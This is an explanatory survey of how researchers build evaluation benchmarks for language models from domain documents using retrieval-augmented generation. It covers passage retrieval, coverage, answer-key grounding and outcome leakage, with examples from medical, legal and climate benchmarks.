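# Generating Evaluation Questions from Domain Documents with Retrieval-Augmented Generation

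## What it means to build a benchmark from documents

Generating evaluation questions from domain documents is a way to build tests for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers collect the textbooks, guidelines or case records of a specialised field, and a language model uses them to write questions and answers. Most of the work is recent, and much of it concerns medicine, law, finance and public administration.

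A benchmark consists of a task, usually a set of questions, and a metric, the rule that turns answers into a score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks and treats each as a stand-in for a phenomenon that nobody can measure directly. In GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is solving word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer.

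An item is one question together with its answer key, the stored answer. For a multiple-choice question, the key is a letter. An open question needs scoring criteria, a list of points that a good answer should contain. When there are thousands of answers to mark, researchers often use another language model, the judge model, to check them against these criteria. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models and found that a judge agreeing with people on 85% of comparisons reached only about 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. Scores can also be consistent but wrong, as with two of the judges that repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly while favouring whichever answer was in a particular position.

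The source corpus is the collection of documents, the generator model writes the test items, and the target model is the one being tested.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation, as *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) defines it, a component called the retriever first fetches documents from an external collection, and the model uses them to write its answer.

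The first step is to cut the documents into passages, also called chunks, often at headings or paragraph breaks. Software then indexes the passages, usually in two ways. A keyword index ranks passages by the words they share with the query, and the standard formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight. The second index uses embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A search for "heart attack" can miss a passage on "myocardial infarction" in the keyword index but find it through the embeddings. The keyword index is often safer for drug names and regulation numbers.

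Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the rankings. Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Healthier LLMs*, used a common formula for this, reciprocal rank fusion:

$$R(d) = \alpha\,\frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{dense}}(d)} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{sparse}}(d)}$$

Here $r_{\text{dense}}$ is the rank of passage $d$ in the embedding search, $r_{\text{sparse}}$ is its rank in the keyword search, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the embedding search relative to the keyword search. The formula favors passages that both searches rank highly. With equal weights, a passage that comes second in both lists scores 0.01613, while one that comes first in one list and fourth in the other scores 0.01601. On 7,929 questions about British public health guidance, the best embedding model ranked the right passage first 76% of the time, compared with 65% for BM25 and 80% for the best merged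 ranking.

The top few passages then go into the model's prompt with the question. This method can scale to very large collections. The entry described in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) used a keyword index, embeddings and a merged ranking over about 922 million passages.

### Retrieval for writing a test, and tests of retrieval

"RAG benchmark" can mean two quite different things, and the literature does not always make clear which.

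In the first, retrieval helps to write the test, and the target model does not need to see any documents. *TESTAGENT* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) starts from a topic such as "disease consultation", retrieves passages on it from medical documents, and has the generator model write questions from them.

In the second, the benchmark tests a retrieval system. *chATLAS* (2026) describes an assistant that answers physicists' questions from the internal documents of ATLAS, a particle physics experiment. To test the assistant, its developers gave a model one document or passage at a time and had it write a realistic question with a reference answer. Writing the questions and answers required no retriever because the model was given the text directly.

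Much of the field chooses the source text for questions without a retriever. *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings* (Filice, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) draws documents from the corpus at random. *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) goes through every suitable passage of its corpus in turn. A retriever is useful in the writing stage when the test builder wants questions on chosen topics, or wants to gather material on one question from several documents.

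The same items can serve both purposes. Harris and colleagues, at the UK Health Security Agency, built PubHealthBench from government guidance and gave it to models closed-book, without the source passages. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, answered 80.0% correctly, a measure of what it had learned about British guidance. A year later Feldman and colleagues ran the items open-book, with a retriever searching the same guidance, and the same model reached 97.9% in the best set-up. That score measures the whole system, and most of the gain came from the retriever and the documents.

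The open-book figure also somewhat overstates the system's performance. Every question came from the corpus, so the corpus always held an answer, and the items cannot test how a system behaves when it holds none. The retriever's scoring assumed one correct passage per question, which *RARE* (2026) points out is an idealisation for specialised collections, where documents often repeat one another. A model may also answer from memory and ignore the passages. Itai and colleagues guard against this by building their items around fictional entities, which no model can have learned about in training.

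### One paragraph, from textbook to item

Suppose a nursing textbook contains this (invented) paragraph:

> A vaccine refrigerator should stay between 2 °C and 8 °C. If it gets warmer than that, staff should mark the stock "do not use", move it to a working refrigerator, and ask the manufacturer for advice before discarding anything.

The test builder names a topic, "vaccine storage", and the retriever returns this paragraph along with one on travel vaccines that mentions refrigeration in passing. The generator model receives both, with an instruction to write a question a nurse might ask. It writes, "The vaccine fridge was at 11 °C when I came in this morning. What do I do with the stock?"

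The model then writes the answer key, which lists the points of a good answer: mark the stock so that nobody uses it, move it to a working refrigerator, and ask the manufacturer before discarding it. Suppose it adds a fourth point, "record the incident in the log". This advice is sensible, but the model drew it from its training rather than from the source paragraph.

A check should catch this. A person or another model compares each point with the passage, removes the fourth, and confirms that the passage is enough to answer the question. The builder then releases the item, noting the passage and edition it came from. Wang and colleagues score an answer by the share of criteria it meets, so a target model that mentions two of the three remaining points gets 0.67.

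In practice, much of the corpus never reaches the released benchmark. Harris and colleagues began with 1,150 documents and cut them into 20,488 passages. A model selected the 7,946 that contained a public health recommendation and were not too long. Generating two questions per passage gave 15,666 usable candidates, of which 14,440 passed an automated search for errors. The researchers then removed questions on withdrawn guidance and evened out the mix of document types, leaving 8,090 questions for the public benchmark.

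### Why researchers let a model write the questions

An obvious reason to have a model write the questions is to save expert time. More than 50 finance professionals helped write the questions for *FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark of financial research, and a team in another field would have to recruit its own experts. Model-written items cost cents. *FinInteract* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous financial questions, reports fees of about $0.31 per accepted item, although its figures imply that only about one candidate passage in nine yielded an accepted item. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) produced question sets in seven subjects for under $15 in total. These sums cover only computing. The *FinInteract* figure leaves out the people who spot-checked 10–20% of the accepted items, and in a field like medicine that checking may well cost more than the computing.

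Public tests also leak into training data, and the score of a model that has seen the answers is a poor measure of its ability. The evidence for this became much more direct in November 2026 with *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. Researchers gave four base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers, reproducing 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points, so the problem varies widely between developers.

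Newly written items avoid this problem, at least until they are published. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses a test whose makers kept the questions, answers and source reports off the public web before release. Harris and colleagues used sources from a public government website, and they assume that models have trained on parts of them. This is not a defect in a test of knowledge, because they wanted to find out whether a model has learned the guidance. They also set aside roughly 4,000 unused questions as a possible private reserve.

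Probably the strongest reason to build a benchmark from documents is that many fields have no test at all. Filice and colleagues worked with two private government collections of a few hundred documents at most, one for citizens' questions and one for officials, whose contents no public benchmark could cover. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) covers teaching, dietetics and caregiving, practical fields that often lack ready-made exam questions but have written guidelines. Demand from companies also seems to be high. Wang and colleagues surveyed 50 firms in the industry and report that 93.3% prioritize domain-specific evaluation. That figure must describe a subgroup, because no whole number of firms out of 50 comes to 93.3%.

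### From reading questions to whole benchmarks

Questions tied to a passage are older than the current models. SQuAD, a reading test from 2016, contains more than 100,000 of them, all written by people. Filice and colleagues describe a line of work on machine-written questions that they call "generate then filter", in which a model writes questions and answers from a document and a second step removes the bad ones. In 2020 Shakeri and colleagues filtered by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to the model that wrote it. Promptagator (2022) and InPars (2023) showed a large language model a few examples and had it write questions for new documents. One filter from this period, still in use, submits the question to a search engine and keeps it only if the source document ranks first. ARES (2024) applied the method to the evaluation of retrieval systems.

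TestAgent appeared in October 2024 and was revised in September 2025. Its contribution was to start from the user's topics, with prompts that also assign a role, and to retrieve material a second time to write scoring criteria for each question. YourBench, a free tool released in April 2025, takes any collection of documents and requires a verbatim quotation to support each answer, so that software can compare the quotation with the source. PubHealthBench appeared in May 2025.

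The practice was already common by then. In the review by Bean and colleagues, which covers papers up to 2024, 31.2% of benchmarks contained data generated by a language model, and 43.3% contained items that their creators wrote by hand. Some benchmarks had both.

### Grounding, traceability and validity

Advocates of document-based benchmarks often point to the link between each item and its source. Three properties are easy to run together here.

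An item is grounded if the source passage supports the question and its answer. It is traceable if a recorded link connects it to the exact passage and document version it came from. A score is valid to the degree that it supports the conclusion somebody draws from it.

The vaccine paragraph shows how a source can support an item's answer even when the item is a poor measure of what the builder claims to test. Take the question "What should staff write on stock from a refrigerator that has become too warm?" with the key "do not use". The passage supports the answer word for word, and the builder can record the page and the edition. Now suppose the builder combines a hundred such items and reports the result as a measure of how well models advise clinics on vaccine storage. A model that replies "quarantined" has given safe advice but loses the point, while another model gets the point and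 might still tell the nurse to throw everything away. The same item would be good in a test of careful reading, with the paragraph supplied. The link to the source is identical in both uses, so it can't show which claim the score supports.

A question can be correctly linked to its source passage and still be faulty. Every question in PubHealthBench can be traced to its source passage, but after experts reviewed a random sample of 800, Harris and colleagues estimated that about 5.5% of the benchmark is ambiguous or invalid. In most of the faulty questions the experts found, an option marked wrong was as good an answer as the one marked correct.

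## Choosing documents and retrieving passages

The source documents limit what a benchmark can test. An answer key can only be as reliable, current and free to publish as the text it is based on, and a generator model will write few good questions on a subject the corpus barely covers.

### What each kind of source can support

Textbooks suit questions about concepts and causes. Their authority comes from the experts who write them and the teachers who adopt them, but they tend to run some years behind research. Copyright is the main practical problem. *ClimaQA* (Manivannan, Jafari et al., 2024) built a test of climate science from graduate textbooks and published the questions, but copyright prevented publication of the books' text, so anyone who wants to check a question against its source has to find the book. Developers may well have trained models on widely used textbooks despite the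 copyright.

Guidelines set out what practitioners should do, so they can be used to write questions about decisions. Chen and colleagues turn each recommended practice into a scenario where somebody breaks it, but the scenario doesn't point out the mistake. They then write multiple-choice questions and dialogues about the scenario. A guideline has authority only where its issuing body does, and only until a new version replaces it. Harris and colleagues had to delete some questions because the British guidance behind them had been withdrawn. Public bodies often allow reuse of their guidelines, but professional societies may not. Guidance on an open website is probably in the training data of most large models.

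Statutes and regulations carry the most authority because their text is itself the rule, and their thresholds, deadlines and exemptions are easy to check word for word. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a system for generating retrieval tests, used United States federal regulations on banking, securities, food and drugs, labour and public welfare. These regulations are in the public domain, and models have very likely trained on them. They also change often, so each test item needs the date of the version it came from. A single section can mislead when a definition elsewhere changes its meaning, so *CoverSynth* joined the sections of each regulation into one document. Testing how courts apply a rule also requires case records.

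A structured knowledge base stores many records with the same fields, such as the symptoms and treatment of each disease, which makes it easy to generate questions in bulk. Wang and colleagues took disease records from OpenKG, a Chinese open-data platform; descriptions of hospital departments from an open-source medical project; and criminal charges and court judgments from 2018 collections. For public administration, they used material from Shanghai's housing savings fund. Most of this was public well before the models they tested, which date from 2024 or earlier, so those models may have trained on it. The legal data also predates amendments to China's criminal law.

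Retrieved records can be unreliable. Wang and colleagues include a TestAgent question about emergency treatment for allergic shock, with scoring criteria that the generator model filled in from retrieved records. Under "recommended diet", the criteria list eggs and sesame seeds, both common causes of severe allergic reactions. A target model that warned the patient about eggs would not earn the point for that criterion, even though the criterion would be correctly linked to its source.

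Good sources can also disagree. Where the disagreement is legitimate, *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test of knowledge of the Islamic scholarly tradition, names a particular work, school or scholar in the question so that only one answer is correct. This would also work for two textbooks with different definitions, or for guidelines from two countries.

The balance of topics in a corpus also carries over to the benchmark. *TSNBench* (2026) generated questions from research documents about time-sensitive networking, a technology for delivering data on schedule. One scheduling mechanism accounts for 36.1% of the questions because researchers have written more about it. That share may not match the mechanism's importance to engineers, and a builder who wants a different balance has to set quotas by topic.

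### Documents newer than the models

Shashidhar and colleagues chose documents by date to avoid any that models had seen in training. Their collection, TEMPORA-0325, contains 7,368 public documents published after 1 March 2025. The documents fall into eight categories: government, business, law, medicine, sport, news, blogs and miscellaneous. A smaller version balances these categories. The models they used had almost certainly finished training before the documents appeared, so they could not have memorised them.

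The protection was temporary, because any model with training data from after spring 2025 may have been trained on the documents. The paper came out on 2 April 2025, so the documents cover about one month. Shashidhar and colleagues also released the collection, TEMPORA-0325, together with more than 150,000 questions and answers based on it. This lets others check the work, but it also makes the material easy to train on. Anyone who wants the same protection when testing a model released in late 2026 has to collect new documents.

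A recent date doesn't guarantee new information. A press release from March 2025 can repeat a rule from 2010, and a question about that rule tests old knowledge. Choosing documents by date probably works better for news and new regulations than for textbooks, since a new edition keeps most of the old text. In a narrow field, only a few documents may appear in a month. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, used only three recent documents, two of them newer than the models' training data.

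Public access to a document also does not imply permission to republish it. The paper on TEMPORA-0325 refers readers to an appendix for licensing details, but the appendix contains only a sample document.

### From file to passage

The first step is to convert the documents to text. Shashidhar and colleagues turn PDFs, Word files and web pages into markdown, a plain-text format that keeps headings, lists and tables, and use a vision model to add a description of each image. Majurski and Matuszek also use markdown but keep only the running text, so they cannot generate questions from charts or tables.

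Tables need care because a number means little without its row and column. *WeQA* (Meyur, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from research articles and reports on the environmental effects of wind farms. It stores each table as HTML and gives it, with its caption, to a generator model, which has to return a question, an answer and the table entry that proves the answer. For one wind project, the model wrote a question about the area of cultivated crops and cited the entry of 55,946 acres.

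Software then cuts the text into passages. The simplest approach is to follow the document's own sections, as Majurski and Matuszek do, which works as long as the author divided the document sensibly. Sharma and colleagues use headings, capitalised labels or numbered clauses, and fall back on blocks of paragraphs when a document has none. They point out that if the software finds no divisions, the whole file becomes one passage, and no questions combining several parts of the document are generated, but no error message appears. They therefore count the passages in each document before generating anything.

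Shashidhar and colleagues cut by meaning instead. They compute an embedding $e_i$ for each sentence $s_i$ and compare neighbouring sentences by cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(s_i, s_{i+1}) = \frac{e_i \cdot e_{i+1}}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert e_{i+1} \rVert}$$

The similarity score is close to 1 when two sentences have similar embeddings. A passage ends after sentence $i$ if it is longer than a set minimum and either the score falls below a threshold or the next sentence would push the passage over a set maximum.

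Any of these methods can separate a rule from its exception. Suppose one passage ends with "Report a storage failure within 24 hours" and the next begins with "Pharmacies have three days". A generator model given only the first passage may write a question about how soon a pharmacy must report a storage failure, with 24 hours as the answer. The first passage appears to support that answer, even though the document gives pharmacies three days.

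A summary of the whole document can supply context that a retrieved passage lacks. For example, a table of ages and doses may not name the drug, because the name is in a heading two pages earlier. Shashidhar and colleagues have a model summarise the document, then give the summary to the generator model along with each passage. The generator must still support its answer with quotations from the passage, so a mistake in the summary is less likely to end up in the answer key.

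Meyur and colleagues use summaries differently. They found that a model working from the original text mostly wrote questions by replacing a sentence's subject or object with a question word. For questions about processes, comparisons and evaluations, they first condensed passages of typically more than 15 sentences into five to eight, and the model wrote its questions from these summaries. When they tested GPT-4, Gemini and Claude models from 2024 with retrieval, the models scored close to zero on comparison and evaluation questions. Meyur and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark is demanding. It could also mean that some answer keys depend on the wording or emphasis of the summaries, which the tested systems never saw because they searched the original documents.

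### Retrieving by topic

To find passages on a topic, Wang and colleagues combine embeddings with BM25 keyword search and then apply a reranker. Embedding search is fast because the software computes all passage embeddings in advance. A reranker takes the query and one passage together and scores how well they fit. This is usually more accurate but too slow for a whole corpus, so the reranker only reorders the shortlist from the first two searches and cannot recover a passage that both missed.

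Retrieving passages by query works well for a person with a question, but it has a drawback for sampling a corpus, because the same query on the same index returns the same passages. TestAgent's medical test has two topics, disease consultation and department introduction. If each topic were a single query returning ten passages, the generator model would receive at most 20 passages, however many questions it wrote.

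The paper prints eight sample questions on the disease topic. Four concern the lungs or airways (SARS, respiratory failure, tuberculous empyema, and objects stuck in children's airways), and none is about cancer, heart disease or pregnancy. Repeated retrieval on one broad topic could produce such clustering, but eight examples chosen for a paper are weak evidence about the whole set.

Varying the query helps only partly. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes "hubs", passages whose embeddings lie close to many others and so turn up for many unrelated queries. Most other passages rarely appear. *HypRAG* (2026) reports running 6,980 queries on 100,000 passages and recording the top ten results for each. In one set-up, 97.45% of the passages never appeared. At least 30% had to be left out, because the queries returned only 69,800 results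 in total, but those results came from only about 2,550 passages, which appeared 27 times each on average. Results varied a great deal with how the embeddings were computed, and the paper's proposed method spread them much more evenly across passages.

*LiveRAG* (2025), a set of questions for a retrieval competition, used narrower queries. A model listed broad topics and then subtopics for each, and *LiveRAG* searched a large collection of web pages for the subtopics. It then removed duplicates, documents that were too short or too long, and documents without suitable factual content. More queries reach more of the corpus, but a model's list of topics is still likely to miss whatever is unusual about a specialised collection, which may be what the builder wants to test.

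### Random passages and document sections

Random sampling avoids these problems because every passage can be selected, but much of any corpus isn't worth asking about. Manivannan and colleagues start each question from a random 2,000-character piece of a textbook. One of their examples is "What is a crucial factor to ensure when collecting data for calibration purposes?" The correct option is consistency in equipment and procedures, and one wrong option is to keep changing the location. A reader who knows nothing about climate science could answer this correctly.

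Sampling by document section gives the builder more control. Meyur and colleagues generated seven types of question from different sections of their reports, and the finished set has 2,072 questions. Knowing the section also helps interpret the results. Models did better on questions from introductions than on questions from sections with tables, equations and figures. Introductions are mostly plain text and resemble the introductions of other reports.

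Majurski and Matuszek go further and use every section of a document. A model lists the topics in each section that could make a difficult question, then writes one question for each. This spreads the questions through the document, although it includes short sections on minor points along with the central ones.

Sampling by section does not keep out trivia. One WeQA question is "Who is the GIS Technician in the 'STUDY PARTICIPANTS' table?" (GIS is mapping software.) The answer is in the document, but it has little to do with judging a wind farm's environmental effects. The question also makes sense only to someone who knows which report it came from, and Meyur and colleagues list this excessive dependence on one document as a limitation of their method. Filtering the passages can help. Harris and colleagues, for example, kept only those with a recommendation.

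### Questions that need several passages

Some questions require information from several places, such as a rule in one section and a definition in another. Shashidhar and colleagues combine passages drawn at random from a document. This takes little computation, but the passages are often unrelated, and the generator model may write two separate questions joined by "and". Manivannan and colleagues add passages similar to the first one. These are on the same subject but may repeat the first passage.

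Sharma and colleagues look for groups of two to four passages that are all necessary to answer a question. A model labels the concepts and references in each passage, and software connects concepts that have similar meanings or whose passages cite one another. A model then searches each cluster of related concepts for these groups. The researchers distinguish two structures. In "parallel aggregation", the passages contribute independent facts, as when a question asks for the reporting deadlines of three agencies. In a "bridge chain", each passage supplies what is needed to find the next. For example, a regulation refers to a category of product, and a second passage gives the limit for that category.

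To test whether the questions needed all of their evidence, Sharma and colleagues removed one supporting quotation at a time and had another model answer from the rest. The model failed for 49–67% of the quotations, depending on the corpus. Otherwise it could still answer, either because the remaining quotations were enough or because it had learned the answer in training. On the two corpora where they also tested questions from another generator, MiRAGE, the model failed for 24% and 41% of the quotations. Even a method designed to produce questions that need several passages often produces questions that need fewer.

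### Measuring coverage

A builder can check how evenly a benchmark covers its corpus. *Coverage, Not Averages* (2026) grouped queries based on the content of the corpus and found differences in retrieval performance that an overall average hid. Sharma and colleagues use two measures from this work: the share of topic clusters with no questions, and the share of documents that belong to at least one cluster with five or more questions.

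On five corpora, existing question sets left 31–59% of the clusters without a question, while the sets from CoverSynth left 0–18%. Having more questions does not by itself ensure coverage. On a collection of fictional company policies, 685 questions written by people missed 57% of the clusters, while 147 generated questions missed 2%. CoverSynth achieves this coverage by repeatedly choosing the documents that have supplied the fewest questions so far and limiting how many questions can come from each source.

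Results on the second measure are more mixed. CoverSynth reached 100% of documents on the federal regulations, against 28% for MiRAGE, but only 76% on a law firm's documents, where MiRAGE reached 99%. With 150 questions, a builder can cover every cluster once or fewer clusters thoroughly. Both measures also weight all parts of the corpus equally, though some parts may matter more to the system's users.

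### TestAgent's 19,392 medical questions

Wang and colleagues report how many questions TestAgent could generate from its knowledge bases. They multiply the number of records by the number of fields in each:

| Domain | Records | Fields per record | Questions listed | Records × fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 1,000 cases | 6 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Legal | 856 charges | 6 | 4,950 | 5,136 |
| Medical | 50 departments | 7 | 350 | 350 |
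| Medical | 808 diseases | 24 | 19,392 | 19,392 |
| Government | 102 affairs | 6 | 612 | 612 |

The figure for charges does not follow from the multiplication. It would be right for 825 charges, so 31 records may have been incomplete, or the figure may be an error. The legal total of 10,950 includes the lower figure.

A larger problem is that the 19,392 medical "questions" are database cells, some of which would make poor questions or none at all. The first field, for example, is the name of the disease. In the record for allergic shock, the field for recommended recipes contains "None", and the fields for recommended medications and detailed medication information list the same products. Other fields cover insurance status and the cost of treatment, which depend on the country and the year.

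Even if every cell is correct, 808 questions about symptoms mostly test one ability, recalling the symptoms of a disease, on 808 diseases. These questions can help find gaps in a model's knowledge, but they leave out abilities that have no corresponding field, such as telling two similar diseases apart. The experiments used 100 conversations per domain, each with an opening question and follow-ups, for a total of 600 questions per domain.

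### A benchmark from climate textbooks

ClimaQA draws its questions from textbooks and has experts check them. Manivannan and colleagues collected 18 graduate- and expert-level books on the physical climate, with a focus on aerosols (fine particles suspended in the air). They wrote questions from five of the books and set the other 13 aside for experiments.

For each question, software picked a random passage and added similar ones, and GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model in 2024, wrote a question and an answer. The model also made some questions harder by adding a reasoning step or a hypothetical situation. When it later answered its own multiple-choice questions with the passages provided, it got about 25% wrong, often because the question or answer key was scientifically inaccurate. Automatic checks removed some of the bad items, and climate scientists reviewed the rest in a web application.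 They judged about 85% of the multiple-choice questions and 90% of the open questions valid. For *TSNBench*, experts discarded 387 of 1,326 generated questions and revised another 185, either because they were stricter or because the questions were worse.

The expert-reviewed part of ClimaQA has 566 items: 245 multiple-choice questions, 161 open questions, and 160 sentences with a missing scientific term. Another 3,000 items have had no expert review. The researchers chose these by filtering new questions with a model they trained on the experts' decisions.

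GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 85.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without any documents. Its score rose to 92.8% with passages retrieved from the five source books, but fell to 81.9% with passages from the 13 unused books. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, scored 67.8% without documents, 89.0% with the source books and 66.9% with the unused ones. If the questions tested general knowledge of climate science, the 13 other textbooks would probably have helped at least a little.

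Manivannan and colleagues suggest that irrelevant passages distracted the models. Another possibility is that many questions depend on details found only in the five source books. Some evidence favours the first explanation. Further training on the 13 books, without retrieval, raised Mistral-7B to 69.8% and Llama-3.1-8B from 70.6% to 75.9%, so those books did contain something useful. But the gains are small, and Mistral-7B improved by less than four points on the missing-term questions. The researchers list their reliance on five textbooks as a limitation. An obvious next step would be to write questions from more of the 18 books, though this would leave fewer books for an experiment like this one.

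## Writing questions from case records

A case record, such as a hospital note, a published case report or a court judgment, describes what happened to one person, while a medical textbook describes the usual course of a disease. Records suit questions about decisions because they contain irrelevant findings and gaps in information, which professionals also have to deal with. But a record usually includes the outcome, so a carelessly written question gives away the answer. It also shows only the decision that one doctor or court made, and a colleague might have decided differently for equally good reasons.

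### From record to question

The builder removes identifying details, cuts the record at the point of decision, and hides the outcome and any later text that reveals it. The question asks for the decision, and the answer key contains the outcome and the stated reasons.

Hospital notes are dated and timed, so records are fairly easy to split by time. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) built a test called BRIE, described in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, from 63,878 notes on 68 patients at Stanford Health Care. They split each record at the note a doctor writes when admitting the patient. The generator model was given this note so that it could write questions a doctor would want answered at that moment, but every answer had to come from earlier notes.

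A published case report is harder to cut into a question, because it is a single narrative by an author who already knew the diagnosis. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu et al., 2025) used a model to choose a "breakpoint" that gives readers enough information to work out the diagnosis without revealing it. The answer key contains the diagnosis and a numbered list of the case report author's reasons for it, each with a quotation from the report.

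*Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021) describes a typical Swiss court decision as having four sections (introduction, facts, considerations and ruling) and gives models only the facts. This does not fully separate the facts from the decision because, as *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) points out, judges usually settle the facts only when they reach judgment, so the facts section already reflects which evidence the judge believed.

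### One admission note, two questions

Suppose a hospital record contains this (invented) note:

> Mrs K., 74, came in on 14 March with two days of breathlessness and pain on breathing in. Knee replacement three weeks ago. Slight cough, temperature 37.9 °C, pulse 112, oxygen saturation 90%. Chest X-ray clear, kidney function normal. Suspect pulmonary embolism. Started heparin, requested CT pulmonary angiogram. Added 15 March: scan shows clot in right lung.

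A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot in the lung, heparin is a drug that stops clots growing, and the angiogram is a scan of the lung's arteries. A generator model might write:

> A 74-year-old woman is breathless three weeks after a knee replacement. Her pulse is 112, her oxygen saturation is 90% and her chest X-ray is clear. Doctors have started heparin and requested a CT pulmonary angiogram. What is the most likely diagnosis?

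The name of the disease does not appear, so a search for it would not flag a problem. But the drug and the scan show what the doctors suspected. The model also left out the cough and the raised temperature, which made a chest infection plausible. Omitting details that turned out not to matter is a less obvious leak, and a search for forbidden words will miss it too.

A repaired version stops before the doctors act:

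> A woman in her seventies has had two days of breathlessness and pain on breathing in. She had a knee replacement three weeks ago. She has a slight cough, a temperature of 37.9 °C, a pulse of 112 and an oxygen saturation of 90%. Her chest X-ray is clear and her kidney function is normal. What would you do next, and why?

The answer key is to suspect a pulmonary embolism and request the scan, because of the recent operation, the fast pulse, and the low oxygen with a clear X-ray. The key should not include the clot itself, which was known only after the scan. Requesting the scan would have been right even if it had shown nothing. Whether to start heparin before the scan depends on how long the scan will take and on the risk of bleeding after surgery, so the builder should accept either choice or leave heparin out of the key.

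### How outcomes leak

Research on predicting court decisions shows how easily outcomes get into the input. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) cites a review of 171 papers that claimed to predict such decisions, of which only 12 did. The others often used the text of final judgments, which includes the verdict.

A model can still reveal the outcome of a case when told to leave it out. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied 33,158 claims before the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal. They predicted the result of each claim from a short description and a model-written summary of the facts. The summary prompt told the model not to state the outcome, but legal experts still marked 25.6% of the 1,128 test claims as leaking it, often because of wording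 such as "respondents failed to".

Watson and colleagues then had a model pick out the suspicious phrases, 200 of the 5,000 three-word phrases their classifier used. A simple classifier trained on those 200 alone predicted results better than law PhD students who read the same summaries. Training without the 200 phrases hardly lowered performance. The researchers conclude that judgments still hold useful information after cleaning. But many leaks may have remained, since a law professor who classified 30 of the phrases agreed with the model on only 53% of them.

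Case reports allow more direct masking. *MMRareBench* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 1,756 questions about rare diseases, written from case reports and their images. Its software removes each report's title, abstract and conclusion. For diagnosis questions, it also hides the captions and replaces the disease's name and synonyms with a placeholder. Treatment questions keep the diagnosis, because a doctor planning treatment would know it. Automated checks, including one for answers left in the text, removed about 30% of the candidate questions. Masking names would not remove a clue like the heparin in Mrs K.'s note.

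*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead reveals each case in stages. In one case, the first question describes a woman's knee pain and asks what her X-ray suggests. A later question tells the target model that she has a malignant bone tumour and asks about chemotherapy. Later questions can reveal the answers to earlier ones, but this isn't a problem as long as the model receives them one at a time.

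### TestAgent's thousand legal cases

TestAgent's "judgment analysis" topic draws on 1,000 cases from CAIL, a collection of Chinese criminal judgments. Datasets for predicting judgments usually pair a description of the facts with the outcome. *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration* (2023) defines the outcome as the law article, the charge and the prison term. Wang and colleagues divide each case into six fields.

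Their prompt gives the generator model the retrieved text and asks for fact-based questions that the text can answer. It has no instruction to cut the case off at a decision or withhold the result. Questions written this way are likely to test reading comprehension, and the experiments suggest that they do. Single questions on judgment analysis mostly tested surface understanding of the case documents, and the target models scored so close to the maximum score that the test barely distinguished them.

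Wang and colleagues responded with six-turn conversations, which they report separated the models 4.3 times as well. Hiding the judgment and asking for the decision might also have made the questions harder, but they did not try it. The paper prints sample questions only for medicine, so readers cannot check how many of the legal questions just ask for the recorded outcome.

### Exam questions from Chinese health records

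*The potential of LLMs in generating questions and answers with EHRs* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares medical exam questions that eight models wrote from patients' electronic health records (EHRs) with questions written by doctors. The study first appeared in 2024 as a preprint, *The Potential of LLMs in Medical Education*, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

The records came from a database of 2,432 Chinese patients aged 65 or over, each with at least one of five chronic diseases, such as diabetes. ChatGLM, one of the eight models, turned the database entries into admission reports, so the questions are based on machine-written summaries. Doctors wrote four example questions with answers, which the researchers included in the prompts (few-shot prompting). Each model then wrote a question for each of 30 randomly chosen reports.

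The researchers selected 30 of the resulting 240 questions for every model to answer. Three doctors with ten years' experience also wrote questions from the reports and answered the selected ones. Three other doctors scored each question and answer from 1 to 5 on four criteria, without knowing who or what had written it. The table gives the scores received by the first three doctors and by four of the models. "Key information" means that a question includes enough information for an examinee to answer it.

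| Author | Questions: key information | Questions: correctness | Questions: total of 20 | Answers: total of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 3.67 | 3.63 | 15.33 | 14.49 |
| ERNIE 4 | 3.53 | 4.57 | 16.47 | 13.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.57 | 4.43 | 16.33 | 12.14 |
| Doubao | 3.20 | 4.03 | 15.26 | 14.27 |
| Qwen | 2.90 | 4.07 | 14.30 | 13.70 |

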